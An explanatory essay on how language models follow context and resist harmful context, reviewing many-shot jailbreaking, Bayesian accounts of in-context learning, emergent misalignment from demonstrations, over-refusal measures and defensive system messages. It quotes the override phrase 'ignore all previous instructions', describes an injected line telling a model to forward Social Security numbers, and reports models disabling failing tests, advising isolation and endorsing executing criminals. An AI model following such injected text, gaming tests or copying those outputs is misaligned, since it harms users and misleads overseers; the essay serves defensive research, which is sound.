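# Following Context Faithfully While Resisting Harmful Context in Language Models

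## What is context, and when is following it a mistake?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on language models, and so do agents that write software. Each prediction is determined by the model's weights and its context. The weights are billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. The context is all the text the model reads before producing its next words, including instructions, documents, worked examples and earlier turns of the conversation. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, an Anthropic lesson for users, calls what a model can recite from its weights alone "parametric memory." Anything training did not supply, such as the contents of a contract or the tone a customer prefers, has to come from the context.

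A model that used its context poorly would be close to useless. But a tendency to follow earlier text can also lead a model to cause harm when the examples are harmful, the character it plays is cruel, or its previous answer was wrong.

### Tokens, windows and roles

Before a model processes a message, software cuts the text into tokens. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, defines a token as a word or a piece of a word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including its own reply. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists a window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and most other recent Claude models, which is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Attached documents, search results and tool descriptions take up room in the window, as do the model's earlier replies, since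 each one becomes input for the next turn. When a long conversation nears the limit, the application can replace the history with a summary written by the model, so the context may differ from the transcript the user sees.

A conversation reaches the model as one long sequence of tokens, so message roles are used to identify who wrote each part. OpenAI uses five: *system* for messages from OpenAI itself, *developer* for the business that builds an application, *user* for the person typing, *assistant* for the model's replies, and *tool* for the output of programs such as a web search. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes these as reserved vocabulary entries that carry structure and no linguistic content. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents that the tokens vary a good deal between model families because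 each developer trains with its own template.

Roles also settle conflicts between instructions. In OpenAI's scheme system messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages. If a developer sets the model up as an algebra tutor that gives only hints, a student who types "ignore all previous instructions" should still get only hints. Assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text carry no authority at all. (OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.)

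A role label does not prove where a message came from, because OpenAI lets developers submit "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. Authority in this sense only determines which instructions the model should obey, and text without authority still affects the model's predictions. For example, an earlier assistant message has no authority as an instruction, but the model still uses it as evidence of how the assistant in this conversation behaves.

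*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) defines the assistant header as the tokens between the user's message and the assistant's reply. In Llama 3.1, a model Meta released for anyone to download, the header consists of a token that closes the user's message, the word "assistant" between two markers, and two line breaks. After those tokens, the most probable next text is whatever an assistant would write.

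### From text predictor to assistant

What an assistant would write depends on its training, which *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict how documents such as books, news articles, code and forum arguments continue. Predicting a forum argument well requires some understanding of the people in it, so the model learns to simulate many characters, or personas. None of them is its default at this stage.

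A pretrained model can work as a crude assistant if someone writes a dialogue between a user and an assistant and lets the model fill in the assistant's last turn. Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 version by Askell and colleagues, who placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. Context alone produced that assistant, so sample conversations with a rude assistant would presumably have produced a rude one.

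Post-training makes the helpful character the default. Developers use many dialogues to adjust the weights so that helpful and accurate replies become more probable and harmful ones less so. As part of this process, refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests, such as requests for help building a bomb. The result is a tendency inside the same predictor rather than a separate filter. After a harmful request and an assistant header, the most likely next words are now an apology and a refusal. This tendency can be weak beyond the start of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) located most of the change in the first few tokens, and Zhang and colleagues found that refusals become rare once a harmful reply is under way. Whether the model refuses therefore also depends on everything else in the context that affects the next token.

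### The same form, useful and harmful

People expect a model to follow demonstrations, personas and prior turns. Each has a harmful version that looks much like the useful one.

A demonstration is an example that pairs a request with an answer. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) gives the textbook case: after a list of English words with their French translations, a model will translate the next English word without being told to. This is in-context learning, which means picking up a task from the context with no change to the model's weights. It also improves summarization, arithmetic and reasoning, and it lets users teach a model tasks they would struggle to put into words. But if the demonstrations pair requests the model would normally refuse with answers that comply, then given enough of them, the model tends to continue the pattern and comply with the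 next request too.

A novelist might ask the model to take on the persona of a thriller's villain. The villain should be menacing, and one who keeps apologizing is badly written. OpenAI allows a milder version of this, in which a user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the default against swearing. Suppose, though, that someone chats with the villain at length, and the model begins to treat that person as the villain would, with threats, manipulation or encouragement to do something dangerous. The instruction may be the same in both cases, but in the second the cruelty is directed at the user instead of staying inside the story. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* draws a similar line, in a discussion of training, between a child who learns to bully and a child who plays a bully in the school play.

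Prior turns are the earlier messages in a conversation, including the model's own. A programmer who has spent an hour with a coding assistant wants the next function to use the same naming style as the last ten, without having to say so. But if the assistant earlier got a failing test to pass by switching it off, the same consistency favors switching off the next failing test too. OpenAI says that when it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject, the model should lean toward treating the earlier context as still relevant. Yet it should not let lower-ranking text, "including its own previous messages", affect how it interprets higher-ranking principles.

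So the form of the context doesn't reliably show whether the model should follow it, and the content of the output may not either. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks to be roasted. The model should generally oblige despite its default policy against abuse, because that default exists for people who have not asked for insults. By contrast, no user or developer can waive the rule against helping with a bomb. Useful and harmful context can also arrive in one message. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues, but the last line of the pasted text is an instruction to search the user's email for Social Security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The model should summarize the tips, leave the email alone and ask the user about the odd line.

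Roughly speaking, following context is a mistake when it leads the model to do something that neither its fixed rules nor the people entitled to instruct it would allow. This leaves plenty of room for dispute over particular cases, but it makes clear that the mistake lies in what the model does with the text, not in reading a harmful example or a villain's speech.

### Two measures that belong together

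Researchers usually measure resistance by the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Many papers call this the attack success rate. Lower is better, but the rate is a poor target on its own. A model that ignored its entire context, including the user's request, would have a rate of zero and be unable to translate a word, stay in character or fix a bug.

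The harmful-compliance rate therefore needs to be paired with a measure of how well the model still uses helpful context. Ackerman and Panickssery built one from a small puzzle. The context contains between one and 64 examples, each a string of sixteen ones and zeros followed by a matching string of the words "even" and "odd". No instructions explain the task, so a model can solve it only by learning from the examples. Any defense that works by making the model ignore examples will lower its accuracy on this puzzle.

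A related problem, which researchers often report alongside this, is over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, such as a question about how to kill a stalled computer process. A model with low over-refusal may still use its context badly, since it could answer every harmless question while ignoring the user's examples and preferences. A single test can also easily underestimate over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues ran several defenses on XSTest, a set of harmless requests with alarming wording, and on ordinary exams. With no defense, Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, refused 14.0% of the XSTest requests. A defense that asks the model whether its own reply was harmful raised that to 20.6%, while raising refusals of harmful replies already under way from almost nothing to at least 95%. Llama Guard 4, a separate model that screens conversations,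 flagged only 1.3% of the XSTest requests, but it flagged 13.2% of the questions in MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge with almost no harmful content.

The study by Ackerman and Panickssery illustrates why the measures should be read together. They gave a small Llama 3.1 model 48 demonstrations of an assistant insulting its user. Two other language models, acting as judges, rated only 3% to 4% of its next replies appropriate. After further training on examples in which the assistant breaks such a pattern, they rated 97% or more appropriate. Accuracy on the even-and-odd puzzle barely changed, and over-refusal fell. But when the judges compared replies in ordinary long conversations side by side, they preferred the original model in 53% of cases and the retrained one in about 20%. The retrained model's replies were acceptable when judged singly, and Ackerman and Panickssery attribute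 the preference to a change of style. This modest drawback did not show up in the puzzle or the over-refusal test.

### Two kinds of remedy

One family of remedies, which we call decoupling, makes the next output depend less on earlier text. It comes in three forms.

The simplest approach is to edit the text. A company that hosts a model can strip role markers from whatever a user pastes in, so that an imitation dialogue no longer looks like a record of the model's own behavior.

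Another form, called steering, adds to or limits a model's activations while it runs. Activations are the numbers that the model computes internally as it reads and writes each token. Ackerman and Panickssery tried to steer with directions that represent the difference between user text and assistant text. Every setting they tried either was too weak to help or disturbed the model's normal use of context along with the harmful pattern. The second measure is meant to detect this disturbance of normal use.

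The last form inserts a check. In one design by Zhang and colleagues, software pauses at regular intervals (for example, every hundred tokens), copies the reply so far, and adds a fresh assistant header to the copy. The model then adds up to twenty tokens to the copy. If they contain a refusal, the software stops the real reply. If not, it discards the copy and the reply continues.

Decoupling is appealing because it does not depend on persuading the model of anything. A text filter deletes role markers regardless of what else the text contains. Engineers can often add such a mechanism to a finished model, measure its effect and remove it if it does damage. The inserted check still depends partly on the model because it draws on existing refusal training, and Zhang and colleagues report that it works better on models with stronger training.

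The other remedy is judgment-based character, the values and reasons that training instills so the model can decide for itself which context to follow. Developers may write these down in a constitution, a statement of how the model should act and why. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced the October 2026 revision, argues that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. Companies differ on how much to rely on such judgment. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's Model Spec as still made up of principles and rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue.

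(The retraining that Ackerman and Panickssery carried out fits neither category well. It changes the weights, as character training does, but it teaches one response to one kind of pattern and gives no reasons.)

Judgment is appealing because it can, at least in principle, distinguish cases that look alike. A prompt containing twenty harmful answers might come from someone who wants the model to write another, or from a content moderator who wants the model to sort them. A mechanism that reduces the influence of all twenty answers treats both people the same way. Similarly, a mechanism that reduces a persona's influence affects both a novelist's villain and a villain who has turned on the user. A model with sound judgment could sort the answers for the moderator and decline to write a twenty-first. The worry is that this judgment depends on the same predictor and context that it is supposed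 to evaluate.

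## Why do useful and harmful examples work in the same way?

A language model tends to continue a list of harmful answers much as it continues a list of translations. If both behaviors have the same cause, a fix that weakens the harmful one might have to weaken the useful one just as much.

### The 2024 scaling result

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) published the best-known measurements in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. (Jailbreaking means getting a model past its safety training.) They put increasing numbers of harmful demonstrations in the context of leading models of the time, including Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and Llama 2. When the final request asked for help with deception, Claude 2.0 complied 0.4% of the time after four demonstrations, 18% after 32 and 73% after 205. The rate reached only 39% for violent or hateful content, but it rose with more demonstrations for every kind of request they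 tried.

A rate reveals little while it is near zero, so they also tracked the probability that a model assigns to a particular harmful answer. They took the negative logarithm of this probability, which is larger the less expected the answer is. A probability of one half gives 0.7, and one in a thousand gives 6.9. The average over many requests fell with the number of demonstrations, n, along a power law:

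average of −log P(harmful answer) = C · n^(−α) + K

If K is zero, the logarithm of the right-hand side is log C − α log n, which is a straight line sloping downward on a graph with logarithmic axes. C sets the line's intercept, which reflects how unlikely a harmful answer is before demonstrations accumulate. α sets how steeply the line falls, which is the speed of in-context learning. The average never falls below K, however long the context.

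The difference between intercept and slope matters for defense. If the slope α is 0.5, four times as many demonstrations halve the average, which cancels safety training that doubles C. With a slope of 0.25, it would take sixteen times as many, and with a slope of zero, no number would be enough.

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised the intercept but left the slope roughly unchanged. They then trained models on harmless replies to contexts with up to ten harmful demonstrations, and tested them with up to 30. Again, only the intercept changed. These models resisted short contexts better, but a long enough context still overcame them. Ackerman and Panickssery later flattened the slope by fine-tuning.

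The same power law held for all six harmless tasks the researchers tested, which were sets of questions on subjects such as trivia, logic and common sense. The base model behind Claude 2.0 (the version before post-training) assigned the correct answer a higher probability as the researchers gave it more demonstrations. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the company's summary of the research, suggests viewing the harmful effect as a special case of in-context learning. That would also explain why larger models, which tend to learn faster from examples, often needed fewer harmful demonstrations.

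Still, a shared curve is only moderate evidence for a shared cause, because power laws arise easily. Anil and colleagues analyze a toy model with a single attention head, a component that carries information forward from earlier tokens. The head averages over all the demonstrations, and the random error in that average shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows, which is enough to produce a power law. So a model could follow the same kind of curve on insults and on trivia while using different components for each. Anil and colleagues warn only that if the same circuits serve both, it may be hard to protect a model without damaging its in-context learning.

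### Inference about the kind of text

A reader who opens a book in the middle can soon tell whether it is a cookbook or a thriller, and expects the next page to match. Language models learn a similar skill in pretraining, because documents tend to stay the same kind of text throughout.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes this in statistical terms. Each context comes from a hidden task, and the examples narrow down which one. The best prediction is an average over the possible tasks, each weighted by its probability given the context, as calculated with Bayes' rule. Training builds an approximation of this answer into the model's parameters, so the model does not work through Bayes' rule when it runs. This makes inference fast but ties it to the assumptions in the training data.

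To compare two hypotheses, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds (the odds before any evidence) by how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. One hypothesis might be "the assistant in this text answers harmful requests" and the other "it refuses them." The calculation doesn't depend on whether the text is useful or harmful, so French translations and harmful answers both count as evidence about what comes next.

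In one of the 2024 results, demonstrations about discrimination alone did not make Claude 2.0 comply with requests for help with deception, but demonstrations on a mixture of other topics did. This fits the explanation above, because a narrow set of examples supports only a narrow conclusion about the assistant.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the idea into a formula and tested it, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. Their contexts contained up to 128 exchanges in which a user asks whether the assistant would say a certain statement. The assistant always answers yes or no as a particular character would, such as a psychopath or a narcissist. They also steered the model along a direction that separates answers in character from answers out of character. Their formula for the odds that the next answer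 is in character is:

log odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here b is the logarithm of the prior odds, N is the number of demonstrations, and γ is the weight of the evidence they carry. The exponent contains a new α, between 0 and 1, which makes each demonstration count a little less than the one before. The steering strength is m, and a is its effect per unit.

Context and steering enter this sum separately. Demonstrations keep adding evidence as the context grows, whereas steering adds the same amount at any length, which makes it equivalent to a change in the prior. Setting the sum to zero gives the number of demonstrations at which the odds are even:

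N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Steering against the character therefore moves the crossover to a longer context without abolishing it.

The researchers fitted the formula's four constants (a, b, γ and α) at some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's answers at others, with a correlation of 0.98. The formula did about as well on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which needed fewer demonstrations. On a harmless task, where the model had to learn scrambled meanings for the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" on sentences from financial news, the correlation was 0.96. This result is better evidence of a common pattern than the resemblance between power laws, since one formula covers the prior, the evidence and the steering in both cases.

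These results have limits. Answering yes to a narcissist's statement is very different from giving someone dangerous help. Very strong steering broke the pattern and pushed the answers toward chance. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages rather than single replies.

### A worked example

Suppose the prior odds that the assistant here answers harmful requests are 1 to 1,000, and each harmful demonstration doubles them. After ten demonstrations, the odds are 1,024 to 1,000, or about even. Every demonstration carries the same weight, but the change looks sudden because the probability of compliance rises from 11% after seven demonstrations to 89% after thirteen. Now suppose a user wants to teach the model an unusual house style with prior odds of 1 to 32. If each example of the style also doubles the odds, five examples make them even.

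A defender could discount all evidence by half, so that each demonstration multiplies the odds by the square root of 2 instead of 2. Reaching even odds would then take 20 harmful demonstrations instead of 10, but learning the house style would also take 10 examples instead of 5.

Lowering the prior on harmful compliance to 1 in a million also raises the number of harmful demonstrations needed to 20, while the model still learns the house style from five examples. But each harmful demonstration shifts the odds as much as before, so ten more bring them to about 1,000 to 1 in favor of complying.

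The selective remedy discounts only the evidence about harmful conduct. At half weight, the model learns the harmful conduct more slowly but still learns the house style at the same rate. At zero weight, it never adopts the harmful conduct, however many demonstrations it sees.

| Remedy (invented numbers) | Harmful demonstrations to reach even odds | Style examples to reach even odds | Odds of complying after 40 harmful demonstrations |
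|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | about 1 billion to 1 |
| Halve all evidence | 20 | 10 | about 1,000 to 1 |
| Lower the harmful prior to 1 in a million | 20 | 5 | about 1 million to 1 |
| Halve evidence about harmful conduct only | 20 | 5 | about 1,000 to 1 |
| Ignore evidence about harmful conduct | never | 5 | 1 to 1,000 |

Constant doubling is a simplification. In the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, later demonstrations add less evidence, so a lower prior or a discount increases the number of demonstrations needed by more. If evidence grew with the square root of the number of demonstrations, either of the first two remedies would raise the number needed from ten to 40 instead of 20. Halving all evidence would also raise the number of style examples needed from five to 20, so the drawback of this indiscriminate remedy grows along with its benefit.

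Ordinary safety training seems to resemble the remedy that lowers the prior. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted a formula with separate terms for the prior and the efficiency of learning from examples. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training and found that post-training lowered the prior on harmful behavior but not the model's ability to learn it from context. This agrees with the higher intercept and unchanged slope that Anil and colleagues found.

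This may not be true of all training, however. In small models that Arora and colleagues trained from scratch on artificial data, training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs changed both the prior and what the models had learned about each task. On real models, the Bayesian formula fitted about as well as rival formulas with no Bayesian basis, so the researchers do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners. The formula describes the behavior well, but a different process inside the model could produce the same behavior.

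### Heads that copy false labels

Discounting one kind of evidence requires something inside the model to target, and an earlier study had found a candidate. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) asked models to classify short texts after demonstrations whose labels were either all correct or all wrong in a consistent way, as if every vegetable were labeled "sport". GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, averaged about 66% accuracy after correct demonstrations and 37% after wrong ones.

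GPT-J computes each prediction in a series of layers. The researchers read off a provisional prediction after every layer and found that the correctness of the demonstrations made little difference in the early layers. After about the thirteenth or fourteenth layer, accuracy improved with correct demonstrations and fell with wrong ones, which is the "overthinking" in the paper's title. When the researchers disabled everything after layer 16, accuracy after wrong demonstrations rose from 37% to 48%, while accuracy after correct ones fell by only about 1.5 points.

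They traced part of the effect to particular attention heads in the later layers. When the item to classify is "beet", these heads attend to the labels that followed "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" and raise the probability of those labels, whether or not they are right.

To test this directly, the researchers picked the five heads that did this most strongly on a toy task and set their output to zero on 14 other datasets. On average, this closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong demonstrations, and lowered accuracy with correct demonstrations by about 1.3 points. Removing five random heads had little benefit. The effect on accuracy with correct demonstrations varied by dataset, with a rise of 1.7 points on a set of poems and a fall of 6 points on a set of hateful comments.

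This is encouraging, since disabling a mechanism that served both kinds of demonstration equally should have hurt performance with one kind as much as it helped with the other. But most of the gap remained, and the study tested wrong labels, not harmful conduct. The finding also did not hold fully in every model. In the larger GPT-NeoX, disabling all the late attention heads did not improve accuracy after wrong demonstrations.

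Following consistently wrong labels may also not always be a mistake. Bigelow and colleagues treated scrambled labels as a harmless task in which the model succeeds by learning the new meanings, while Halawi and colleagues treated much the same kind of demonstration as a falsehood for the model to resist. Removing the copying heads would presumably make it harder for users to teach new label meanings on purpose, and a test with correct demonstrations cannot detect this loss.

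### Does a shared mechanism force a tradeoff?

Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, argues that language models' vulnerability to harmful context is deeply tied to the in-context learning that makes them useful, so removing it without severely undermining their capabilities would be intrinsically difficult. A 2023 result by Wolf and colleagues, which Anil and colleagues cite, offers some theoretical support. It holds that if a model does Bayesian inference over its context, then for any behavior the model is capable of, some sufficiently long prompt can elicit it.

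I think the pessimism is justified for remedies that treat all context alike, as the halved evidence in the worked example shows, but not for remedies that depend on what the context contains. A color copier uses the same parts for a contract and a banknote, yet many copiers will not copy banknotes because they detect a pattern on them. Likewise, a model can process useful and harmful examples with the same machinery and still treat them differently, if some part of it responds to the difference. The theoretical result does not rule this out, because it concerns whether some harmful prompt exists and leaves open how much useful learning a model must give up to resist a particular kind of harmful context.

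Language models respond, at least in part, to the difference between harmful and harmless demonstrations. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, mixed harmful demonstrations with harmless ones, in which an assistant helpfully answers an ordinary request, and then tested four models on 1,404 harmful requests. The two kinds of demonstration did not have the same effect in any of the four models, as they would have if the models had learned only that "the assistant complies".

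Adding harmless demonstrations while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed lowered harmful compliance in Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 4 31B. It made no significant difference in OLMo 3.1 32B and raised compliance very slightly in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which resisted harmful demonstrations throughout. Dai and Patel suggest that Llama and Gemma take the harmless examples as signs of a helpful and harmless assistant. If so, answering a request can be evidence for either hypothesis above, depending on the request.

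Training can separate a general readiness to help from a readiness to help with harm. Dai and Patel compared versions of OLMo from successive stages of training. After the stage that used only example replies, harmless demonstrations made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. After preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse replies, the demonstrations no longer had this effect. This evidence comes from only one model.

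Some models also copied the format of the demonstrated answers while refusing the request, so they were still learning from the context without learning to comply.

None of this is a complete remedy, since harmful demonstrations still raised compliance substantially in three of the four models, but the Bayesian account suggests what a remedy would have to do. Harmful demonstrations raise the odds of compliance because they are more probable in a text where the assistant complies than in one where it refuses. If training included many texts in which an assistant refuses despite a long history of harmful answers, such a history would be about as probable whether the assistant then complied or refused. It would no longer be evidence for compliance, while examples of a house style would be as strong evidence for that style as before.

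The comparison with the copier is imperfect because banknotes carry a pattern that lets machines recognize them, and harmful demonstrations have no such mark. A model has to identify them from their content and from what the user wants done with them. The more often it makes mistakes, the more a selective remedy will hurt people such as the moderator who needs twenty harmful answers sorted.

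## When does a model copy harmful behavior rather than read about it?

The harmful text is the same whether a model is asked to sort the moderator's twenty harmful answers or to write a twenty-first for someone else. To do the first without doing the second, the model must respond to something besides that text. This may be continuation framing, which presents material as behavior to continue rather than information to consult. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, measured the effect of this framing by keeping a set of harmful answers fixed and changing how they reached the model.

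They looked for emergent misalignment, in which bad behavior in one narrow area spreads to unrelated questions, rather than counting how often the model complied with harmful requests. Researchers first saw this in models trained on narrow sets of bad examples, and Afonin and colleagues later produced it using only examples in the context. It is a demanding test of copying because the model has to carry the behavior over to a new subject, as when it reads reckless advice about money and then gives reckless advice about loneliness.

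### Eight answers as demonstrations and as documents

Each context contained eight pieces of bad advice about either finance or extreme sports. In the demonstration version, each piece followed the question it answered, and the context ended with a new question and an empty slot for the response. In the document version, the same advice appeared word for word as snippets to consult, without the original questions.

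Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered 64 new questions. The researchers did this with ten separate sets of eight answers, which gave 640 replies for each version and subject. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as broadly misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

With financial advice, 30.6% of replies were misaligned after demonstrations and 0.6% after documents, a gap of 30.0 points. With sports advice, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%, a gap of 31.6 points before rounding. For both subjects, misalignment was higher after demonstrations in all ten sets of examples, but the gap ranged from 11 to 44 points depending on the set.

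One question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. After seeing demonstrations, Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family back home to force "complete immersion". After reading documents containing the same advice, it said that feeling isolated was normal and suggested learning a few basic phrases.

Of the 64 questions, 29 were close to the subject of the bad advice because they concerned money, physical danger, medicine, crime or people in distress. On the other 35, the gap was still 27.4 points for finance and 30.0 for sports. The researchers also tried 35 new questions, from a set designed to bring out bad traits, with four text layouts. Demonstrations led to misaligned replies 53% to 68% of the time. Documents led to no misaligned replies in seven of the eight combinations of layout and subject, and to misaligned replies 11.4% of the time in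 the other.

A model acting as judge can be wrong, so two people rated 320 of the original replies without knowing which version had produced them. A third rater helped settle their few disagreements. The resulting rates were 31.3% versus 0% for finance and 26.3% versus 1.3% for sports.

### Harmful content and an invitation to continue it

Demonstrations and documents differ in several ways at once, including superficial ones such as the documents' header and lack of a question-and-answer layout. Liu and colleagues therefore presented one set of financial answers to Gemini in eight ways. Removing the header from the documents left the rate at zero. Restoring the questions and answers but labeling them as negative examples also gave zero, and labeling them as other people's cases gave 0.8%. A log of an assistant's past responses, with no request to continue it, gave 3.9%. Adding an instruction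 to keep to the style of the earlier text raised the rate to 52.3% for the log and 68.0% for the documents.

This is encouraging for the moderator because labeling the answers as something to examine was enough to stop Gemini from copying them, at least with this one set.

The instruction might have disturbed the model regardless of what the documents contained. To check, the researchers wrote safe documents on the same subjects, each within two words of its harmful counterpart's length, and tested all four combinations of instruction and document type on the 35 unrelated questions.

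| Documents | Instruction to continue the pattern | Misaligned replies, finance | Misaligned replies, sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | No | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Harmful | Yes | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Safe | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Safe | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Neither harmful content nor the instruction had much effect by itself. This table is less surprising than it looks, because asking a model to adopt the attitude and decision rule of reckless text is close to asking for recklessness. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following predicts the same pattern. The gap between demonstrations and documents is more informative because the demonstrations contained no such request, though their layout, with its empty slot, seems to have had the same effect as one.

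The distinction also matters for systems that search a collection of documents before answering. In one test, researchers retrieved eight documents per question from a collection that was half harmful and showed Gemini the same eight under both framings. Gemini gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of finance questions and 2.6% of sports questions when the prompt presented the documents as evidence, compared with 18.8% and 54.5% when it presented them as behavior to follow. These questions were on the same subject as the documents. The harmful behavior spread less to unrelated questions, and for finance the difference between framings was not statistically significant.

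In a test with a single set of financial examples, Gemini gave misaligned replies about 40% of the time after two, four or eight demonstrations, but only 7.8% of the time after 64, as refusals became more common. In the many-shot results, by contrast, evidence for harmful compliance kept accumulating as examples were added. Because the test used only one set, the decline could be due to the particular examples added rather than their number. Still, it is a reason not to assume that short and long harmful contexts work in the same way.

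### Models that did not copy

The effect depends heavily on the model. xAI's Grok 4.1 had a gap of 10.9 points with financial advice. Kimi K2.5 had almost no gap with financial advice, but a gap of 6.2 points after examples of false beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 had no gap because they gave no misaligned replies, even after demonstrations.

The tests of these last three models had only 32 replies per condition. Zero out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, so the result rules out an effect as large as Gemini's but not one as large as Kimi's. Older open models from the Qwen and Mistral families also showed no consistent gap, even with 128 demonstrations in some cases, but many of them refused or became incoherent rather than reading the examples and answering the new question well.

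If a model responds internally to continuation framing, a selective remedy might target that response. Liu and colleagues looked for such a response in GPT-OSS-20B and found a direction in its activations that stood out when harmful content came with an instruction to continue. The direction was fitted on financial examples but also worked for sports. However, steering against it lowered the share of misaligned replies from 20.3% to 12.5% at best, and steering along unrelated directions had similar effects. The direction might help developers detect such prompts, but the researchers could not use it to control the behavior.

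### Who appears to have written the text

The tests so far put the harmful answers inside a single message. In a deployed system, the model's earlier replies and tool output have their own role labels. Liu and colleagues therefore placed the harmful answers in either earlier assistant messages or tool output, then asked one of the 35 fresh questions, with or without an instruction to continue the pattern.

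Without the instruction, neither kind of history had much effect, and the share of misaligned replies stayed between 0% and 4.8% on both Gemini and Grok. On the same 35 questions, Gemini had given misaligned replies more than half the time when the demonstrations were typed into one message with an empty slot. The comparison is across two experiments, but it suggests that a history of bad replies under the model's own name is not enough to make the model copy them. An empty slot makes the whole message a text to complete, whereas the model can still treat a user's question after a bad history as a new question.

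With the instruction, the source of the history affected Grok much more than Gemini. Gemini gave misaligned replies 52.4% of the time after an assistant history of financial advice and 44.8% of the time after a tool history. For sports, both rates were 45.7%. Grok's rates fell from 35.2% after an assistant history to 1.0% after a tool history for finance, and from 19.0% to 1.9% for sports. When asked how society should treat criminals, Grok recommended executing all of them if the harmful answers were in its own earlier messages. If the same answers came from a tool, it declined to continue the pattern and recommended rehabilitation and fair courts.

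The evidence for Grok's distinction is fairly strong but not conclusive. The confidence intervals exclude zero, yet after correction for multiple tests the p-values were 0.094 and 0.063, short of the usual threshold of 0.05. The figures for Gemini are probably too low. A person who rated eleven of its replies under the instruction judged all eleven misaligned, whereas the model acting as judge had flagged two. (The sample deliberately included some hard cases, so it does not give a corrected rate.)

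One possible reason for the difference is that models vary in how clearly they register which messages are their own. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same text in an assistant, a user or a system message and examined 25 open models. In 13 of them, the activations distinguished the assistant version from the other two. Only seven models, all among those 13, could recognize the message as their own when asked. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 when the text was in its own message and at most 0.07 when it was in a user or system message. This recognition disappeared when the researchers replaced the activations' values along a few directions with those for a user message.

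If Grok registers authorship and Gemini mostly ignores it, that would fit what Liu and colleagues found, but this is a guess because their study did not include either of these closed models. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models often infer who is speaking from how a text sounds rather than from its role label.

### A system message that changes the framing

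If framing can make a model copy harmful material, it may also be able to prevent the copying. Liu and colleagues took user messages that had led Gemini to continue harmful material, some with direct requests and others with false claims of authority. They then sent the same messages again with a system message that described the material as untrusted evidence.

Without the system message, 40.0% to 56.2% of replies were misaligned, depending on the subject and the kind of request. With it, none of the 105 replies in each of the four conditions were misaligned. Allowing for chance, the true rate in each condition could be as high as 3.5%.

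A model that ignored the material would also score zero, so the researchers checked whether Gemini could still use it. In a separate task, Gemini had to find a verification code that appeared only in the untrusted material. It succeeded in all 64 trials under each system message they tried, even though the material also contained an attempt to force a wrong answer. Without a system message, one such attempt cut its success to 15 of 64 trials.

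This is an impressive result for a short system message, but the check covers only whether the model can still consult the material to find a code. The researchers did not test whether a user could still teach the model through examples, such as samples of a house style. Learning from examples requires the model to continue them, which the system message discourages.

The experiments also did not include attacks optimized against the defense or attacks spread over several turns. The system message both identifies the material and carries high authority, so their effects cannot be separated. The whole study has a similar problem, because presenting text as a demonstration or as evidence changes the model's task as well as the text's label, and the gap measures the effect of both.

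Models also differ in how much authority they give a system message. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models harmless instructions that could not all be followed in one reply. In one example, the operator's policy requires one style of capitalization for field names, while the user, a tool result and a saved note each specify a different one. They kept the wording fixed and varied the order of the instructions and the message roles in which they appeared.

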